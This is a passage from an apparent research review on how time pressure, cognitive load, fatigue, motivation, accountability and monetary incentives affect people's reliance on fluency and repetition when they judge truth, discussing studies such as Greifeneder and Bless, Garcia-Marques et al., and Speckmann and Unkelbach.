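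A deadline increases reliance on recognition but not on fluency, which is puzzling because both are signs of earlier exposure. Part of the reason may be that the knowledge competing with recognition takes longer to use. To decide that a familiar city is small, a person has to recall facts about it and work out what they imply about its population. A trivia statement already names the fact in question, and anything the person knows about it tends to come to mind while they are reading. Haste also leaves intact the difference between recognizing a city and not recognizing it, whereas ease is a matter of degree and may be harder to feel when a person is rushed.

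Researchers also measure the two differently. The usual statistical model of the recognition heuristic estimates r, the probability that someone follows recognition and ignores the rest of what they know. Let a be the share of pairs in which the recognized city really is the larger one, and b the probability that further knowledge leads to the right answer. The probability of choosing the recognized city is then

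r + (1 − r) × [ab + (1 − a)(1 − b)]

If a deadline stops people from using their knowledge and they fall back on recognition, r goes up. But the truth effect could stay the same if a deadline made people use their knowledge less for both repeated and new statements. These explanations are inferences from how the tasks differ, and experiments would have to vary one difference at a time to test them.

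The evidence on recognition is also more mixed than the deadline result suggests. In *Think or blink*, Hilbig, Scholl and Pohl (2010) argued that intuition should reduce the use of simple rules, because intuition combines a lot of information without effort, and a shortcut is most useful to someone working through a problem step by step. They asked German students to compare the 16 largest Canadian cities in pairs, and told them either to think carefully or to follow their gut. In the first experiment, with 19 students, r was 0.77 for those told to think carefully and 0.69 for those told to follow their gut. In the second, 37 students had to pick the smaller city, and the figures were 0.72 and 0.63.

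The students who followed their gut feelings took a median of 1.0 second in the first experiment and 1.3 seconds in the second, well inside the two-second limit of the later study. A fast answer is therefore not necessarily based on one cue. The difference in r rests on small groups, one with only eight people, and it barely shows in the raw choices. With the estimates from the first experiment, the formula implies that careful thinkers chose the recognized city in 89% of the relevant pairs and intuitive ones in 87%. The researchers also pooled all the students' choices for their tests, which can make a difference look more certain than it is when people vary. Still, the result gives reason not to treat "intuitive", "fast" and "based on a simple cue" as the same thing. In an unpublished truth-effect study from 2011, Nadarevic and Rinnewitz gave similar instructions and found no difference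 between intuitive and careful judgments.

Deadlines have a clearer effect on logical reasoning. In the argument "All flowers need water; roses need water; therefore roses are flowers," the conclusion is true but does not follow, since many things that need water are not flowers. Belief bias is the tendency to accept such arguments because the conclusion is believable, or to reject valid ones because it is not. When Evans and Curtis-Holmes (2005) gave people ten seconds per argument, belief bias increased substantially and people gave substantially fewer logically correct answers. The researchers explained this as competition between fast judgment based on belief and slower analysis, which the time limit cuts short.

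Thompson et al. (2018) dispute that explanation, citing evidence that people can reach answers based on logic or probability as quickly as answers based on belief. The deadline effect therefore does not show that belief is always the faster route, and it may depend on how many steps a problem takes. Belief bias also differs from reliance on fluency, because a conclusion's content is what makes it believable. Evidence that haste favours belief over logic therefore does not show that it favours text that is easy to read.

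Research on other choices suggests that the effect of time pressure depends on whether people have to search for information. Many experiments on choice under time pressure used Mouselab, a program that hides each piece of information in a box until the participant opens it with the mouse. Glöckner and Betsch, in *Multiple-reason decision making based on automatic processing*, argued that people in these experiments may have turned to simple strategies because opening boxes takes time, rather than because they couldn't combine the information. When the researchers made all the information visible from the start, people weighed and combined the cues extremely quickly.

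Bobadilla-Suarez and Love (2017), in *Fast or Frugal, but Not Both*, found that a decision rule that uses less information can take longer to apply. They compared tallying, which counts the cues in favour of each option, with Take-the-Best, which uses only the most reliable cue that distinguishes the options. People were slower with Take-the-Best and did worse with it under time pressure, because they had to find the right cue among the others and keep their attention on it. When the researchers changed the layout to make that cue easier to find, the result reversed.

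*How Time Pressure Amplifies Framing Effects in Risky Decision-Making* (April 2026) links time pressure more directly to how people search for information. A framing effect occurs when people choose differently depending on whether the same outcomes are described as gains or losses. Under time pressure, participants avoided risk more strongly when choosing between gains and sought it more strongly when choosing between losses. Eye tracking showed that they also looked at less of the available information and focused on the parts that fitted the frame.

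Most of these results fit the parallel constraint satisfaction model, in which a time limit matters mainly when people have to search for information. The null result for trivia fits because the participants had nothing to look up. But none of the experiments above varied fluency in a task that required a search. As a first step, Nadarevic and colleagues suggest putting truth judgments under time pressure when people also have other cues, such as the source of a statement.

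### A fast answer followed by a second look

Most deadline experiments compare different people, but in a two-response experiment the same person answers quickly and then can reconsider. Bago, Rand and Pennycook (2020) used this method in *Fake news, fast and slow* to test whether thinking helps people recognize false news or mainly helps them defend their political side.

The main experiment had 1,012 online participants, each of whom judged 16 real headlines from social media. Half of the headlines were true and half false, and half favored Republicans and half Democrats. Participants in the two-response condition had seven seconds to judge whether each headline accurately described a real event while remembering a pattern of five dots in a four-by-four grid. They then saw the headline again and answered without a time limit or a memory task. A comparison group answered only once, without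 either constraint. An earlier version of the experiment, with 623 other participants, used politically neutral headlines.

After thinking again, people believed false headlines less, while their belief in true ones hardly changed. From the first answer to the second, the odds of accepting a true headline relative to a false one grew by a factor of about 1.4 for political headlines and about 1.6 for neutral ones. People were more willing to believe headlines that suited their party, but this tendency was no stronger in their second answer than in their first.

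When headlines went against their politics, people who had already given a quick answer ended up less accurate than people who had answered only once, accepting more of the false headlines and fewer of the true ones. Bago and colleagues found a similar effect for neutral headlines, but none for headlines that suited people's politics. A chance to revise is therefore not always as good as having time from the start.

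These results show that thinking improves accuracy, but they do not isolate fluency, because Bago and colleagues did not vary how often people had seen a headline or how easy it was to read. Thinking again could have helped because people recalled relevant facts, noticed that a story was implausible, or finished reading. The seven-second limit was the average time people in a pretest took to read a headline, so slower readers may have had to answer before they had finished.

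Accuracy can improve while reliance on repetition stays the same. Suppose people at first accept 40% of repeated false headlines and 30% of new ones, then accept 30% and 20% after reflection. They reject more falsehoods, but repetition still raises acceptance by ten percentage points. Research on individual differences suggests this can happen. Bago and colleagues found that people with higher scores on the Cognitive Reflection Test were better at telling true headlines from false ones, especially in their second answers. But in seven studies with 2,196 participants, De Keersmaecker and colleagues (2020) found no evidence that people who think more analytically show a smaller truth effect.

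In a two-response experiment, participants read each headline again before giving their second answer, and the second reading should make the headline more fluent. Relying on that extra fluency should have made false headlines more believable the second time, but participants found them less believable. The benefit of thinking therefore outweighed any influence of the added fluency, but experimenters cannot measure that influence with this design. To do so, they would have to collect both answers for headlines that participants had seen earlier and for new ones, then compare the truth effect between the first and second answers.

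They would also have to separate the two constraints on the first answer. Bago and colleagues applied the deadline and the dot pattern together to minimize deliberation, so their results cannot show how much of the difference came from the lack of time and how much from the memory load.

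## Memory load, divided attention and fatigue

Cognitive load is the demand that a second task, such as holding digits in mind, places on working memory or attention. Deadlines did not increase the truth effect, but some experiments suggest that load makes people rely more on ease. Greifeneder and Bless found this with the ease-of-retrieval procedure, in which judging by ease and judging by content lead to opposite answers.

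### Judging while remembering a number

In their first experiment, 87 students at the University of Mannheim recalled either two or five arguments for a new quarterly surgery fee, then answered four questions about their attitude to it. While answering, half had to remember an eight-digit number and had at most seven seconds per question. The load began only after recall, because distracted students might otherwise have thought of different arguments or found recall harder, and their ratings would not have shown how they used what came to mind.

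The second experiment was about assertiveness instead of the fee. 80 students recalled two or eight times they had been assertive, then rated their own assertiveness. This time the comparison group also had to remember a number, but only a two-digit one, so both groups were doing two tasks at once.

| Experiment | Condition | Rating after recalling few | Rating after recalling many | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
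| 1: surgery fee | Eight-digit number | 3.81 | 2.81 | < .07, one-tailed |
| 1: surgery fee | No number | 3.46 | 4.29 | < .09, one-tailed |
| 2: self-assertiveness | Eight-digit number | 5.46 | 4.82 | < .10, one-tailed |
| 2: self-assertiveness | Two-digit number | 4.40 | 5.65 | < .02 |
| 3: surgery fee | Eight-digit number, ease informative | 6.11 | 4.79 | < .08, one-tailed |
| 3: surgery fee | Eight-digit number, ease uninformative | 3.59 | 5.41 | < .05 |

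All ratings are on nine-point scales. In the first two experiments, people remembering the eight-digit number gave higher ratings after recalling few items than after recalling many, as would be expected if they judged by ease. The others did the reverse, which is consistent with judging by content. The interaction was statistically significant in both experiments.

The separate comparisons are weaker. Their p-values come from one-tailed tests, which count only differences in the predicted direction. The usual two-tailed test would double them, and none of the three groups that apparently judged by ease would then show a significant difference. Combining the three results with equal weight gives a two-tailed p-value of about .015, which is more convincing, but only if no failed attempts went unpublished. The size of the shift is also uncertain. In the first experiment, the difference between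 the two groups' differences was 1.83 points, with a 95% confidence interval from almost zero to about 3.6.

Response times in the second experiment support the same interpretation. People with the two-digit number took 4.70 seconds per judgment after recalling two occasions and 5.86 seconds after recalling eight, presumably because eight occasions take longer to weigh. People with the eight-digit number took about four seconds either way (4.05 and 3.91), which makes sense if they relied on a single feeling. The times also count against the idea that people with spare capacity only noticed how many occasions they had listed, since noticing the number would take no longer for eight than for two.

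In both experiments, however, the seven-second limit applied only to people with the eight-digit number, so the results do not cleanly separate load from time pressure. The questions that checked whether the load had worked also combined trouble concentrating with feeling rushed. The limit probably cut off few answers, since people under load finished with about three seconds to spare on average, but knowing about it could still have hurried them.

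Greifeneder and Bless also asked people how hard recall had felt. In the second experiment, people who found it harder tended to rate themselves lower under heavy load (a correlation of −.23, not significant) and higher under light load (.33, significant). These correlations may partly reflect the main result, because people who had to recall eight occasions also found the task harder.

The third experiment tested the role of felt ease more directly. All 43 participants, male students, remembered an eight-digit number while judging the surgery fee. While they were recalling arguments, the screen's background changed from white to yellow. The experimenters told some of them that the colour had no influence on verbal creativity. To give the others a reason to discount how recall had felt, they told those recalling two arguments that yellow helped creativity and those recalling five that it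 hurt.

Participants with a reason to discount the feeling judged by content, even under load. Load therefore seems to make people more likely to use ease without forcing them to. By contrast, Menon and Raghubir had reported in 2003 that participants under load kept relying on ease after learning that it might be uninformative. Greifeneder and Bless suggested that the earlier warning, which described how easy other people found the task, was too weak to make anyone change strategy. That is plausible, but the third experiment had only about eleven people per condition, and all of them were under load, so it cannot show whether load makes a misleading feeling harder to discount.

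### Load and careful judgment

Garcia-Marques, Silva and Mello (2016), in *Judging the Truth-Value of a Statement*, tested the truth effect under memory load and varied how carefully people tried to judge. In the first experiment, 113 students heard statements such as "Crocodiles sleep with their eyes closed" and rated how interesting they were. Then they memorized a string of eight characters. Half wrote it down at once, before rating the truth of ten repeated and ten new statements, and half kept it in mind while rating them. Within each group, the instructions asked some people for their first intuition and others for a careful, accurate judgment.

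The table shows how often people gave a rating on the "true" side of the seven-point scale.

| Instructions and load | Repeated statements | New statements | Truth effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful, no load | 70.8% | 46.1% | 24.7 points |
| Careful, load | 80.5% | 40.9% | 39.6 points |
| First intuition, no load | 85.0% | 45.7% | 39.3 points |
| First intuition, load | 75.8% | 42.3% | 33.5 points |

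Only the careful judges without a load differed reliably from the rest. Repetition raised their ratings by 1.03 points, still a considerable effect, compared with an average of about 1.59 points in the other three groups. The 95% confidence interval for that difference runs from about 0.1 to 1.0 points, so the reduction could be trivial or large. Garcia-Marques and colleagues did not track which statements were true, so it is unclear whether care made anyone more accurate.

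Load increased the truth effect by about 15 percentage points among people trying to be careful but appeared to lower it slightly among those following their intuition, a pattern that the heuristic-systematic model predicts. Averaged over both sets of instructions, load had no reliable effect. An experiment that distracts people without first getting them to care about accuracy could therefore easily find no effect.

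A lack of motivation is a less convincing explanation for the null results with deadlines, because Nadarevic and colleagues stressed accuracy in the last of those experiments.

In their second experiment, Garcia-Marques and colleagues varied colour contrast instead of repetition. The participants, 62 female students, rated 40 new statements, half in colours that stood out from the white background and half in pale ones. Contrast had no overall effect on the ratings. People following their intuition rated the easily readable statements slightly truer (4.21 against 4.09), whereas those judging carefully rated them slightly less true (4.23 against 4.33). The reversal was clear only among careful judges without a load. The other three groups together rated readable statements truer, as is usual, but the difference was only just significant (p = .047).

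Garcia-Marques and colleagues suggested that careful judges noticed the colours, realized that readability might bias them, and overcorrected. Repetition might not have triggered the same correction because people consider familiar content a reasonable basis for belief. The experiment tested neither explanation, and the reversal needs replication because only 62 people were divided among four groups. Still, if judges did overcorrect, removing distractions could replace one bias with another, with careful judges rating a clear answer lower because it is easy to read.

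The second experiment also recorded how long each judgment took.

| Instructions | No load | Load |
|---|---|---|
| Careful | 10.6 seconds | 8.8 seconds |
| First intuition | 5.1 seconds | 8.9 seconds |

Garcia-Marques and colleagues inferred that people under load took extra time to make up for having less working memory. That fits the intuitive judges, who took almost four seconds longer with a load than without one, but not the careful judges, who were faster under load. The intuitive judges could also have spent the extra seconds rehearsing the letters rather than thinking about the statement. Still, people under load were free to take more time. Greifeneder and Bless had added their seven-second limit to stop people from easing the load in this way.

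### Distraction at first exposure

In all of these experiments, the load began after people had heard the statements or recalled the arguments. Distraction while people first read or hear a statement can also change the truth effect, but it does so by affecting what they remember later.

In 1992, Begg, Anas and Farinacci divided people's attention during this first phase. According to Garcia-Marques and colleagues, the truth effect grew and deliberate recollection contributed less. Mitchell, Dodson and Schacter (2005), in *fMRI Evidence for the Role of Recollection in Suppressing Misattribution Errors*, explain this through source memory, which is memory for where information came from. People can discount a statement's familiarity if they recall where they met it, but otherwise they may take the familiarity as a sign of truth. A second task during exposure weakens source memory, making this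 mistake more likely.

A simplified version of the process-dissociation procedure, the method Begg and colleagues used to separate recollection from familiarity, shows how this works. Suppose people hear statements from two speakers and know that one always tells the truth and the other always lies. Let c be the probability that they later remember who made a statement, and f the probability that they call it true on familiarity alone when they do not remember. The probability of a "true" answer is then

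- c + (1 − c) × f for the honest speaker's statements
- (1 − c) × f for the liar's statements

If c is 0.5 and f is 0.6, people accept 80% of the honest speaker's statements and 30% of the liar's. If distraction lowers c to 0.2 and f stays the same, they accept 68% and 48%. People now believe many more lies, although familiarity is no more persuasive than before. They also believe fewer true statements, so distraction during exposure should make repetition more convincing when remembering the source would have given people a reason for doubt, but not in general.

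Hawkins and Hoch (1992), often mentioned alongside this work, found in *Low-Involvement Learning* that repetition increased belief more when people had processed consumer trivia in a less involving way. But they varied people's task, not how busy they were. According to Hassan and Barber, the less involved participants rated how easy the statements were to understand, and the more involved ones rated how true they were. The result fits the much smaller truth effect that Ye and colleagues found across studies in which people judged truth from the start. Someone rating comprehension is not necessarily more distracted than someone rating truth, so the study is weak evidence about load.

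More recent experiments found that distraction can have the opposite effect. Ly, Bernstein and Newman (2024), in *An ongoing secondary task can reduce the illusory truth effect*, had predicted that a second task would increase the truth effect. They showed participants each trivia claim for three seconds, then underlined one word and asked whether it had fewer than three vowels. Some participants did this task when they first saw the claims, some before each truth rating, some both times, and some not at all. The table gives the difference in truth ratings between repeated and new claims, on a six-point scale, for the second experiment (181 online participants) and the third (162 university participants).

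| When people did the vowel task | Truth effect, experiment 2 | Truth effect, experiment 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 0.61 | 1.26 |
| At first exposure | 0.29 | 0.77 |
| Before each truth rating | 0.41 | 0.79 |
| Both times | 0.04 | 0.36 |

The truth effect was largest without a second task, and its size differed reliably across the four groups in both experiments. In direct comparisons calculated from the published figures, only the group with the task in both phases clearly differed from the group without it. With the task in one phase only, the reduction could be due to chance (p-values from about .05 to .33). The first experiment, with 132 people, had also compared a task in both phases with no task and found no reliable difference.

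The results offer limited evidence about load during judgment because participants finished counting vowels before they gave each truth rating. In the experiments with digits or letters, participants did both tasks at once. Those who counted vowels in the first phase also worked through it at their own pace, while the others saw each claim for ten seconds. This difference cannot explain the whole pattern, because people who counted vowels only before the ratings also saw each claim for ten seconds.

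Ly and colleagues proposed that counting vowels draws attention away from a claim's meaning. In the referential theory, people who barely take in the meaning should form weaker links between the things a statement refers to. Two other results fit this explanation. Participants who did the vowel task more accurately showed a larger truth effect (average correlation of .25 across four experiments), perhaps because they were more attentive throughout or better at doing two things at once. Ye and colleagues compared studies and found a larger effect where people had seen each statement for more than five seconds at first exposure, although the difference was not reliable under every assumption about missing data.

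Distraction at first exposure may therefore have two opposing effects. It can weaken memory for the source, which leaves familiarity unexplained and makes the truth effect larger. It can also weaken memory for the statement itself, which makes the statement less familiar and the truth effect smaller. Which effect is stronger probably depends on how much the second task interferes with understanding and whether the source gave people a reason to doubt the statement. The dual-process prediction is about how much weight people give to ease when they make the judgment, and neither effect requires that weight to change.

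### Why load and time pressure may have different effects

In the heuristic-systematic model, load and time pressure both reduce capacity. But they restrict people differently. A deadline shortens everything a person does before answering, including reading and searching memory. A load doesn't reduce the time available but adds a second task, and people can decide how to divide their effort between the two.

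People may respond to a memory load by trying harder. Gawronski's *Attitudinal Effects of Stimulus Co-occurrence and Stimulus Relations* found signs of this in three experiments on how people learn to like or dislike products. Students saw pharmaceutical products next to pictures of healthy or unhealthy conditions, with the word "causes" or "prevents" between them. A product that prevents tooth decay is good, even though it appears beside a picture of tooth decay. To recognize this, people have to process the relation as well as the picture, which should be harder under load. During learning, some students had to remember an easy string, "h7", and others a hard one, "h7%r5K$3". Later they had one second to say whether they would choose each product.

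A statistical model estimated the probability that the relation determined a student's choice. This probability was higher with the hard string than with the easy one: 0.33 against 0.29 in the first experiment, 0.32 against 0.29 in the second, and 0.30 against 0.23 in the third. In the third experiment, the estimate for students with no string was 0.29, about the same as for those with the hard one. Gawronski suggested that people who expected the hard string to interfere put more effort into learning, while those with the easy string saw no need to.

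The difference was small but remained in the combined data from 1,424 students given an easy or hard string. Gawronski proposed the explanation only after seeing the results, and acknowledged that it may not apply to heavier loads. Students rated even the hard string below the middle of the difficulty scale on average. The experiments also did not involve fluency. But if the explanation is right, a null result under load does not prove that a process needs no capacity, because people may have compensated with extra effort.

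When an experiment compares a memory load with no load, any difference in judgments could come from reduced capacity or from the added goal of remembering the string. Gawronski therefore preferred to compare a hard string with an easy one. By that standard, the second experiment by Greifeneder and Bless, which compared eight-digit with two-digit numbers, is stronger evidence than their first.

Load has increased reliance on ease in some experiments, while deadlines have not. A likely reason is that the judgments differed. Weighing eight memories of one's own behaviour takes time and attention, so a distraction can disrupt it. What people know about a trivia statement often comes to mind at once, so there is less to disrupt. Extra effort and extra time cannot explain the difference, because if people can compensate for a load but not for a one-second deadline, the deadline should have the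 larger effect.

The deadlines may also have weakened the feeling of ease itself, which the load could not have done because Greifeneder and Bless distracted people only after they had felt how easy or hard recall was.

These differences do not explain the first experiment by Garcia-Marques and colleagues, which used trivia and still found that careful judges relied more on repetition under load. That result needs a larger replication before it is strong evidence against the deadline experiments. None of the experiments varied load and time limits separately. Doing so with the same statements and the same instructions to be careful would show whether load and time limits have different effects or whether the discrepancy comes from the choice of task.

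### Fatigue

Fatigue differs from holding digits in mind, although it is often treated as another form of low capacity. A digit load ends when the person reports the number, whereas fatigue builds up over hours of work or after poor sleep and may make people less willing, rather than less able, to think hard. In the heuristic-systematic model, a drop in either willingness or ability should increase reliance on ease.

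The experiments above do not test this prediction, since none tired people out or deprived them of sleep. Ye and colleagues examined factors that might change the truth effect, but fatigue was not among them. Hassan and Barber raised it as a possible problem in their own studies, in which people read trivia for over an hour on phones or computers. They suggested that boredom and wandering attention might have made the truth effect larger. But they did not compare long sessions with short ones, and the correlation that Ly and colleagues found suggests the reverse, because people who did worse on the second task were less influenced by repetition.

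Research on ego depletion offers indirect evidence about short bouts of effort. This is the idea that self-control draws on a limited resource, so that one demanding task leaves people worse at the next. Many early experiments supported it, but large replications found little or no effect. *A Multilab Preregistered Replication of the Ego-Depletion Effect* (Hagger et al., 2016) combined results from 23 laboratories and 2,141 participants and found an average effect of 0.04 standard deviations (95% confidence interval −0.07 to 0.15). *A Multisite Preregistered Paradigmatic Test of the Ego-Depletion Effect* (Vohs et al., 2021) tested 3,531 people at 36 sites and estimated an effect of 0.06, which was also not reliably different from zero.

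These replications measured self-control rather than reliance on fluency, and their demanding tasks were short. Given their results, it is unwise to assume that a few minutes of hard work will make people rely more on fluency. They are much weaker evidence about the effects of a full day of work or a night without sleep.

Even if fatigue reduces careful thinking, it could either strengthen or weaken the effect of fluency on judgment. Tired readers may take in less of a text, so it would feel less familiar when they see it again. Fatigue can also lower people's mood, and Ruder and Bless found in 2003 that people in a sad mood relied less on ease of retrieval than people in a happy one. A direct test would need to tire people after they first read the statements, so that everyone began the truth judgments with similar memories, and to measure how easy the statements felt. Worse judgments late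 in a long annotation session would not by themselves show greater reliance on fluency, because tired annotators could also make more random errors.

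## Motivation, accountability and stakes

According to the heuristic-systematic model, people who care about getting a judgment right should rely less on fluency, provided they also have the time and attention to think. Studies of ease of retrieval have found mixed support for this prediction. In studies of the truth effect, paying people for correct answers has made little difference.

### Personal relevance and ease of retrieval

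Rothman and Schwarz (1998), in *Constructing perceptions of vulnerability*, asked each participant to recall three or eight behaviours, either ones that raise the risk of heart disease or ones that lower it. Recalling three was fairly easy and recalling eight was hard. Participants who did not see heart disease as relevant to themselves judged their risk by how easily the behaviours came to mind. They felt more at risk after recalling three harmful behaviours than eight, and less at risk after recalling three protective behaviours than eight. Participants with a family history of heart disease, for whom the question mattered more, judged by what they had recalled, so a longer list of harmful behaviours made them feel more at risk.

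Tormala, Petty and Briñol reported nearly the opposite in 2002. In three studies, participants read a persuasive message and then listed a few or many thoughts for or against it. Those who considered the message carefully were influenced more by their thoughts when they had listed only a few, which is the ease-of-retrieval effect. Those who gave it little thought were influenced more when they had listed many, apparently because they went by the number. Wänke and Bless had also found in 2000 that highly motivated people relied on ease. In 2007, Greifeneder and Bless cited four papers in which people with little motivation relied on ease and two in which highly motivated people did.

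Some of this disagreement could be due to chance. Weingarten and Hutchinson calculated that, leaving out the largest experiments, studies of this kind had an average of 25 people in each condition. That gives only a 45% chance of detecting an ease-of-retrieval effect of the usual size. If motivation made no difference and an experimenter tested motivated and unmotivated people separately, the chance of a significant effect in exactly one group would be 2 × 0.45 × 0.55, or about 50%, and either group would be equally likely to show it. Researchers could therefore find plenty of apparent support for both sides. Chance is a less convincing explanation when the effect reverses in one group, as it did among people with a family history of heart disease.

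That reversal may have occurred because the participants who judged by content had more settled beliefs, rather than because they thought harder during the experiment. Experimenters cannot assign a family history at random, and people who have one may already hold a firm view of their own risk. Weingarten and Hutchinson found that the ease-of-retrieval effect reversed among people with extreme or settled attitudes.

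### Ease as a sign of which thoughts to trust

Both sides could be right if people use ease in two ways. Someone who is not thinking hard may use it as a shortcut, assuming that many examples exist if a few come to mind easily. Someone thinking carefully also evaluates their own thoughts, and may trust a thought more because it came easily. Tormala and colleagues call this self-validation. In their studies, careful participants were more confident in their thoughts when they had produced only a few, and this confidence accounted for the ease-of-retrieval effect.

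Suppose a careful judge adds up the arguments they have thought of, weighting each by their confidence in it. Two arguments held with 90% confidence would count for 1.8, and eight held with 20% confidence would count for 1.6, so the shorter list would be slightly more persuasive. If confidence in the eight arguments fell only to 50%, they would count for 4, and the longer list would be much more persuasive. Careful judges can therefore find either the shorter or the longer list more persuasive, depending on how much the difficulty of recall lowers their confidence.

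This may help explain why the two sets of studies disagree. People are unlikely to doubt that they smoke just because smoking was the eighth risk they thought of, but the eighth argument they think of against a policy may well seem weak. This is a guess based on how the tasks differ, and an experiment would have to use both kinds of material to test it.

The reconciliation also does not predict which simple cue a careless judge will use. People who were not thinking hard relied on ease when judging their risk of heart disease, but on the number of thoughts when judging a persuasive message.

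Briñol, Petty and Tormala (2006), in *The Malleable Meaning of Subjective Ease*, described ease to some participants as good and to others as bad. The usual ease-of-retrieval effect appeared with the first description and reversed with the second. A judge who pays attention to ease may therefore count it for or against a thought, depending on what they think ease means.

### What the wider record supports

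Weingarten and Hutchinson's meta-analysis separated two kinds of motivation. The first, depth of processing, covered anything other than personal involvement that made people think more or less deeply. For example, experimenters encouraged accuracy, put people in a sad mood or distracted them with a second task. The second, involvement, covered personal relevance and traits such as need for cognition, which is how much a person enjoys effortful thinking.

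The ease-of-retrieval effect was smaller when people processed information more deeply, as the heuristic-systematic model predicts. But it was slightly larger when they were more involved, as Tormala and colleagues had argued.

Neither result isolates motivation. The studies of depth include distraction, which affects capacity, and the studies of involvement mix experimental manipulations with personality differences. The involvement result is also small and depends on which studies had usable statistics. Weingarten and Hutchinson had to leave out a 2003 study by Florack and Zoabi, one of the four papers on the other side of the dispute, and one of the three studies by Tormala and colleagues.

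The same meta-analysis gives some indication of what changes when the effect weakens or reverses. Weingarten and Hutchinson split the difference in judgments between recalling few and many items into a part mediated by how easy recall felt and the remainder. They did this for standard conditions and for conditions in which researchers expected the effect to shrink or reverse. Positive numbers mean that recalling few items shifted judgments in the direction that ease predicts.

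| Part of the effect | Standard conditions | Conditions meant to weaken or reverse it |
|---|---|---|
| Through felt ease | 0.11 | 0.04 |
| Through anything else | 0.11 | −0.21 |

Felt ease still influenced judgments somewhat in the second set of conditions, but other factors outweighed it. The second row accounts for about four fifths of the total change between the two columns. This suggests that people often keep using ease when they think harder, and that their judgments change mainly because they give more weight to content.

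That conclusion is tentative because the second column includes both experiments on motivation and experiments in which researchers gave people another explanation for the feeling of ease. People's reports of how easy recall felt are also imprecise, so some of the influence of ease may appear in the second row.

A 2011 review by Greifeneder, Bless and Pham, which supplied many of the factors in the meta-analysis, describes five kinds of influence on people's use of feelings, including how intensively they think and how relevant the feeling seems to the judgment. On present evidence, greater motivation reduces reliance on ease in some tasks, but it may not do so in a new one.

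### Accountability

Accountability is the expectation of having to explain or justify a judgment to someone else. In their 1999 review, *Accounting for the Effects of Accountability*, Lerner and Tetlock concluded that people think more carefully and self-critically mainly when they learn, before forming an opinion, that they will be accountable to an audience whose views they do not know.

Both conditions matter because people can prepare for questions in easier ways than reconsidering their judgment. A reviewer who knows that the editor likes a manuscript can simply agree. A reviewer who has already recommended rejection can look for reasons to defend that decision. Lerner and Tetlock added that accountability works better when the audience is well informed and cares about how people reached a judgment rather than the outcome alone.

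Careful thinking does not remove every bias. According to the same review, accountability helps when people have paid too little attention to the information in front of them, and helps less when they lack the training to use it. For fluency, this suggests that accountability should help someone who could check a long answer for errors but has not bothered to. It should help much less with obscure trivia, since the statement contains nothing to check.

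No published experiment seems to test directly whether accountability changes the truth effect. Some of the closest evidence comes from Chaiken's early persuasion experiment, where expecting to discuss a proposal led students to rely on its arguments rather than on the speaker's likeability. But people may find it easier to discount a speaker's likeability than a feeling of their own, such as fluency. In the last of the deadline experiments by Nadarevic and colleagues, all participants expected feedback on their accuracy, so there was no comparison group without it.

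Self-validation is another reason for caution, because accountable people might examine their own thoughts more closely and still use ease to decide which ones to trust.

### Paying for correct answers

Most participants in truth-effect experiments lose nothing by being wrong, so they may rely on repetition because they have no reason to try harder. Speckmann and Unkelbach (2021), in *Monetary incentives do not reduce the repetition-induced truth effect*, tested this by paying for correct answers. They recruited 321 people on a university campus and showed them 60 trivia statements for 1.5 seconds each. Participants then judged those statements and 60 new ones as true or false. In the high-bonus group, each correct answer earned 10 cents and each wrong one cost 10 cents, so a perfect score would have earned €12. The stakes were half as large in the medium-bonus group, and a third group received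 no bonus.

Participants called 63.3% of the repeated statements true and 50.7% of the new ones, a truth effect of 12.6 percentage points. The bonuses did not reliably change this effect (p = .13). They made participants slower but not more accurate. The slower responses suggest that participants tried harder.

| | High bonus | Medium bonus | No bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 110 | 105 | 106 |
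| Average time per judgment | 4.24 seconds | 4.31 seconds | 3.79 seconds |
| Correct answers | 52.1% | 51.3% | 52.5% |

Speckmann and Unkelbach combined the two bonus groups and found a slightly smaller truth effect than in the group with no bonus (p = .048). They had not planned this comparison and advised against relying on it. The size of the difference is also unclear. They report averages of 12.1 points with a bonus and 13.4 without, a gap of 1.3 points, but the p-value implies a gap of about 4. Either way, most of the truth effect remained with a bonus.

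Their Bayesian analyses favour no effect of bonuses. The stronger result, a Bayes factor of 20.6, concerns whether bonuses changed how often people said "true" overall. For the unplanned comparison of the truth effect, the data were 6.4 times more probable if bonuses make no difference than if they do. As with the deadline experiments, that ratio depends on the software's default settings.

A more basic limitation is that participants lost almost no money by relying on repetition. Half of the repeated statements were true, and so were half of the new ones, so someone who knew nothing about the topics would have been right half the time whether or not they relied on repetition. Only people with relevant knowledge could lose money by trusting repetition instead, and participants knew very little, calling true statements true only about four percentage points more often than false ones.

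The actual rewards were correspondingly small. At 52.1% correct, someone in the high-bonus group would have given about five more right answers than wrong ones, worth around 50 cents. Participants did not see their earnings as they worked, so the promise of €12 could still have motivated them. The experiment shows that money does not help people who have little information to judge by, but it is weaker evidence about people who could find the right answer with some effort.

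Brashier and Rand reported a similar result in a 2021 preprint. They paid people for accuracy on one randomly chosen judgment out of 16 and repeatedly reminded them of the reward, but found no change in the truth effect.

Much larger sums have also had little effect on other errors of judgment. In *Cognitive Biases*, Enke, Gneezy and colleagues (2023) offered university students in Nairobi a bonus of up to $1.30 or up to $130 for correct answers. The larger bonus exceeded the typical participant's monthly income. All 1,236 students first completed a different task without a bonus, so the researchers could also compare paid with unpaid performance.

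The experiment covered four well-known biases. One task tested base-rate neglect, such as overestimating the chance that a woman with a positive mammogram has breast cancer by ignoring how rare the disease is. Another tested anchoring, in which an irrelevant number influences an estimate. The other two tasks were a logic puzzle about which cards to turn over to test a rule, and the Cognitive Reflection Test, whose problems have tempting wrong answers.

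Students spent about as long on the tasks with the small bonus as with none. The large bonus increased the time they took by about 40%, but it reliably improved their answers only on the Cognitive Reflection Test, by about 0.2 standard deviations compared with the small bonus. Even with the large bonus, error rates ranged from 40% to 90% across tasks. The results rule out improvements larger than 3 to 18 percentage points, depending on the task. Enke and colleagues also asked 68 researchers and students familiar with experimental economics to predict the outcome. These forecasters expected performance to improve by an average of 25% with the small bonus and by another 25% with the large one.

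Enke and colleagues suggested that high stakes make people rely less on intuition, which helps only if they know how to solve the problem. For example, many people can work out that the ball in the bat-and-ball problem costs 5 cents once they question their first answer, but someone who does not know how to combine the accuracy of a medical test with the rarity of a disease will not work it out by trying harder.

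The researchers did not vary fluency, so applying this explanation to the truth effect is an inference. If it does apply, paying for accuracy would do little when people judge trivia they cannot check, but could reduce their reliance on ease when they have the knowledge or means to check. An experiment could test this by offering accuracy bonuses to people judging repeated statements with and without access to a search engine. All of these payments rewarded accuracy, whereas a fixed payment per completed item rewards speed.

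### Thinking style and cognitive ability

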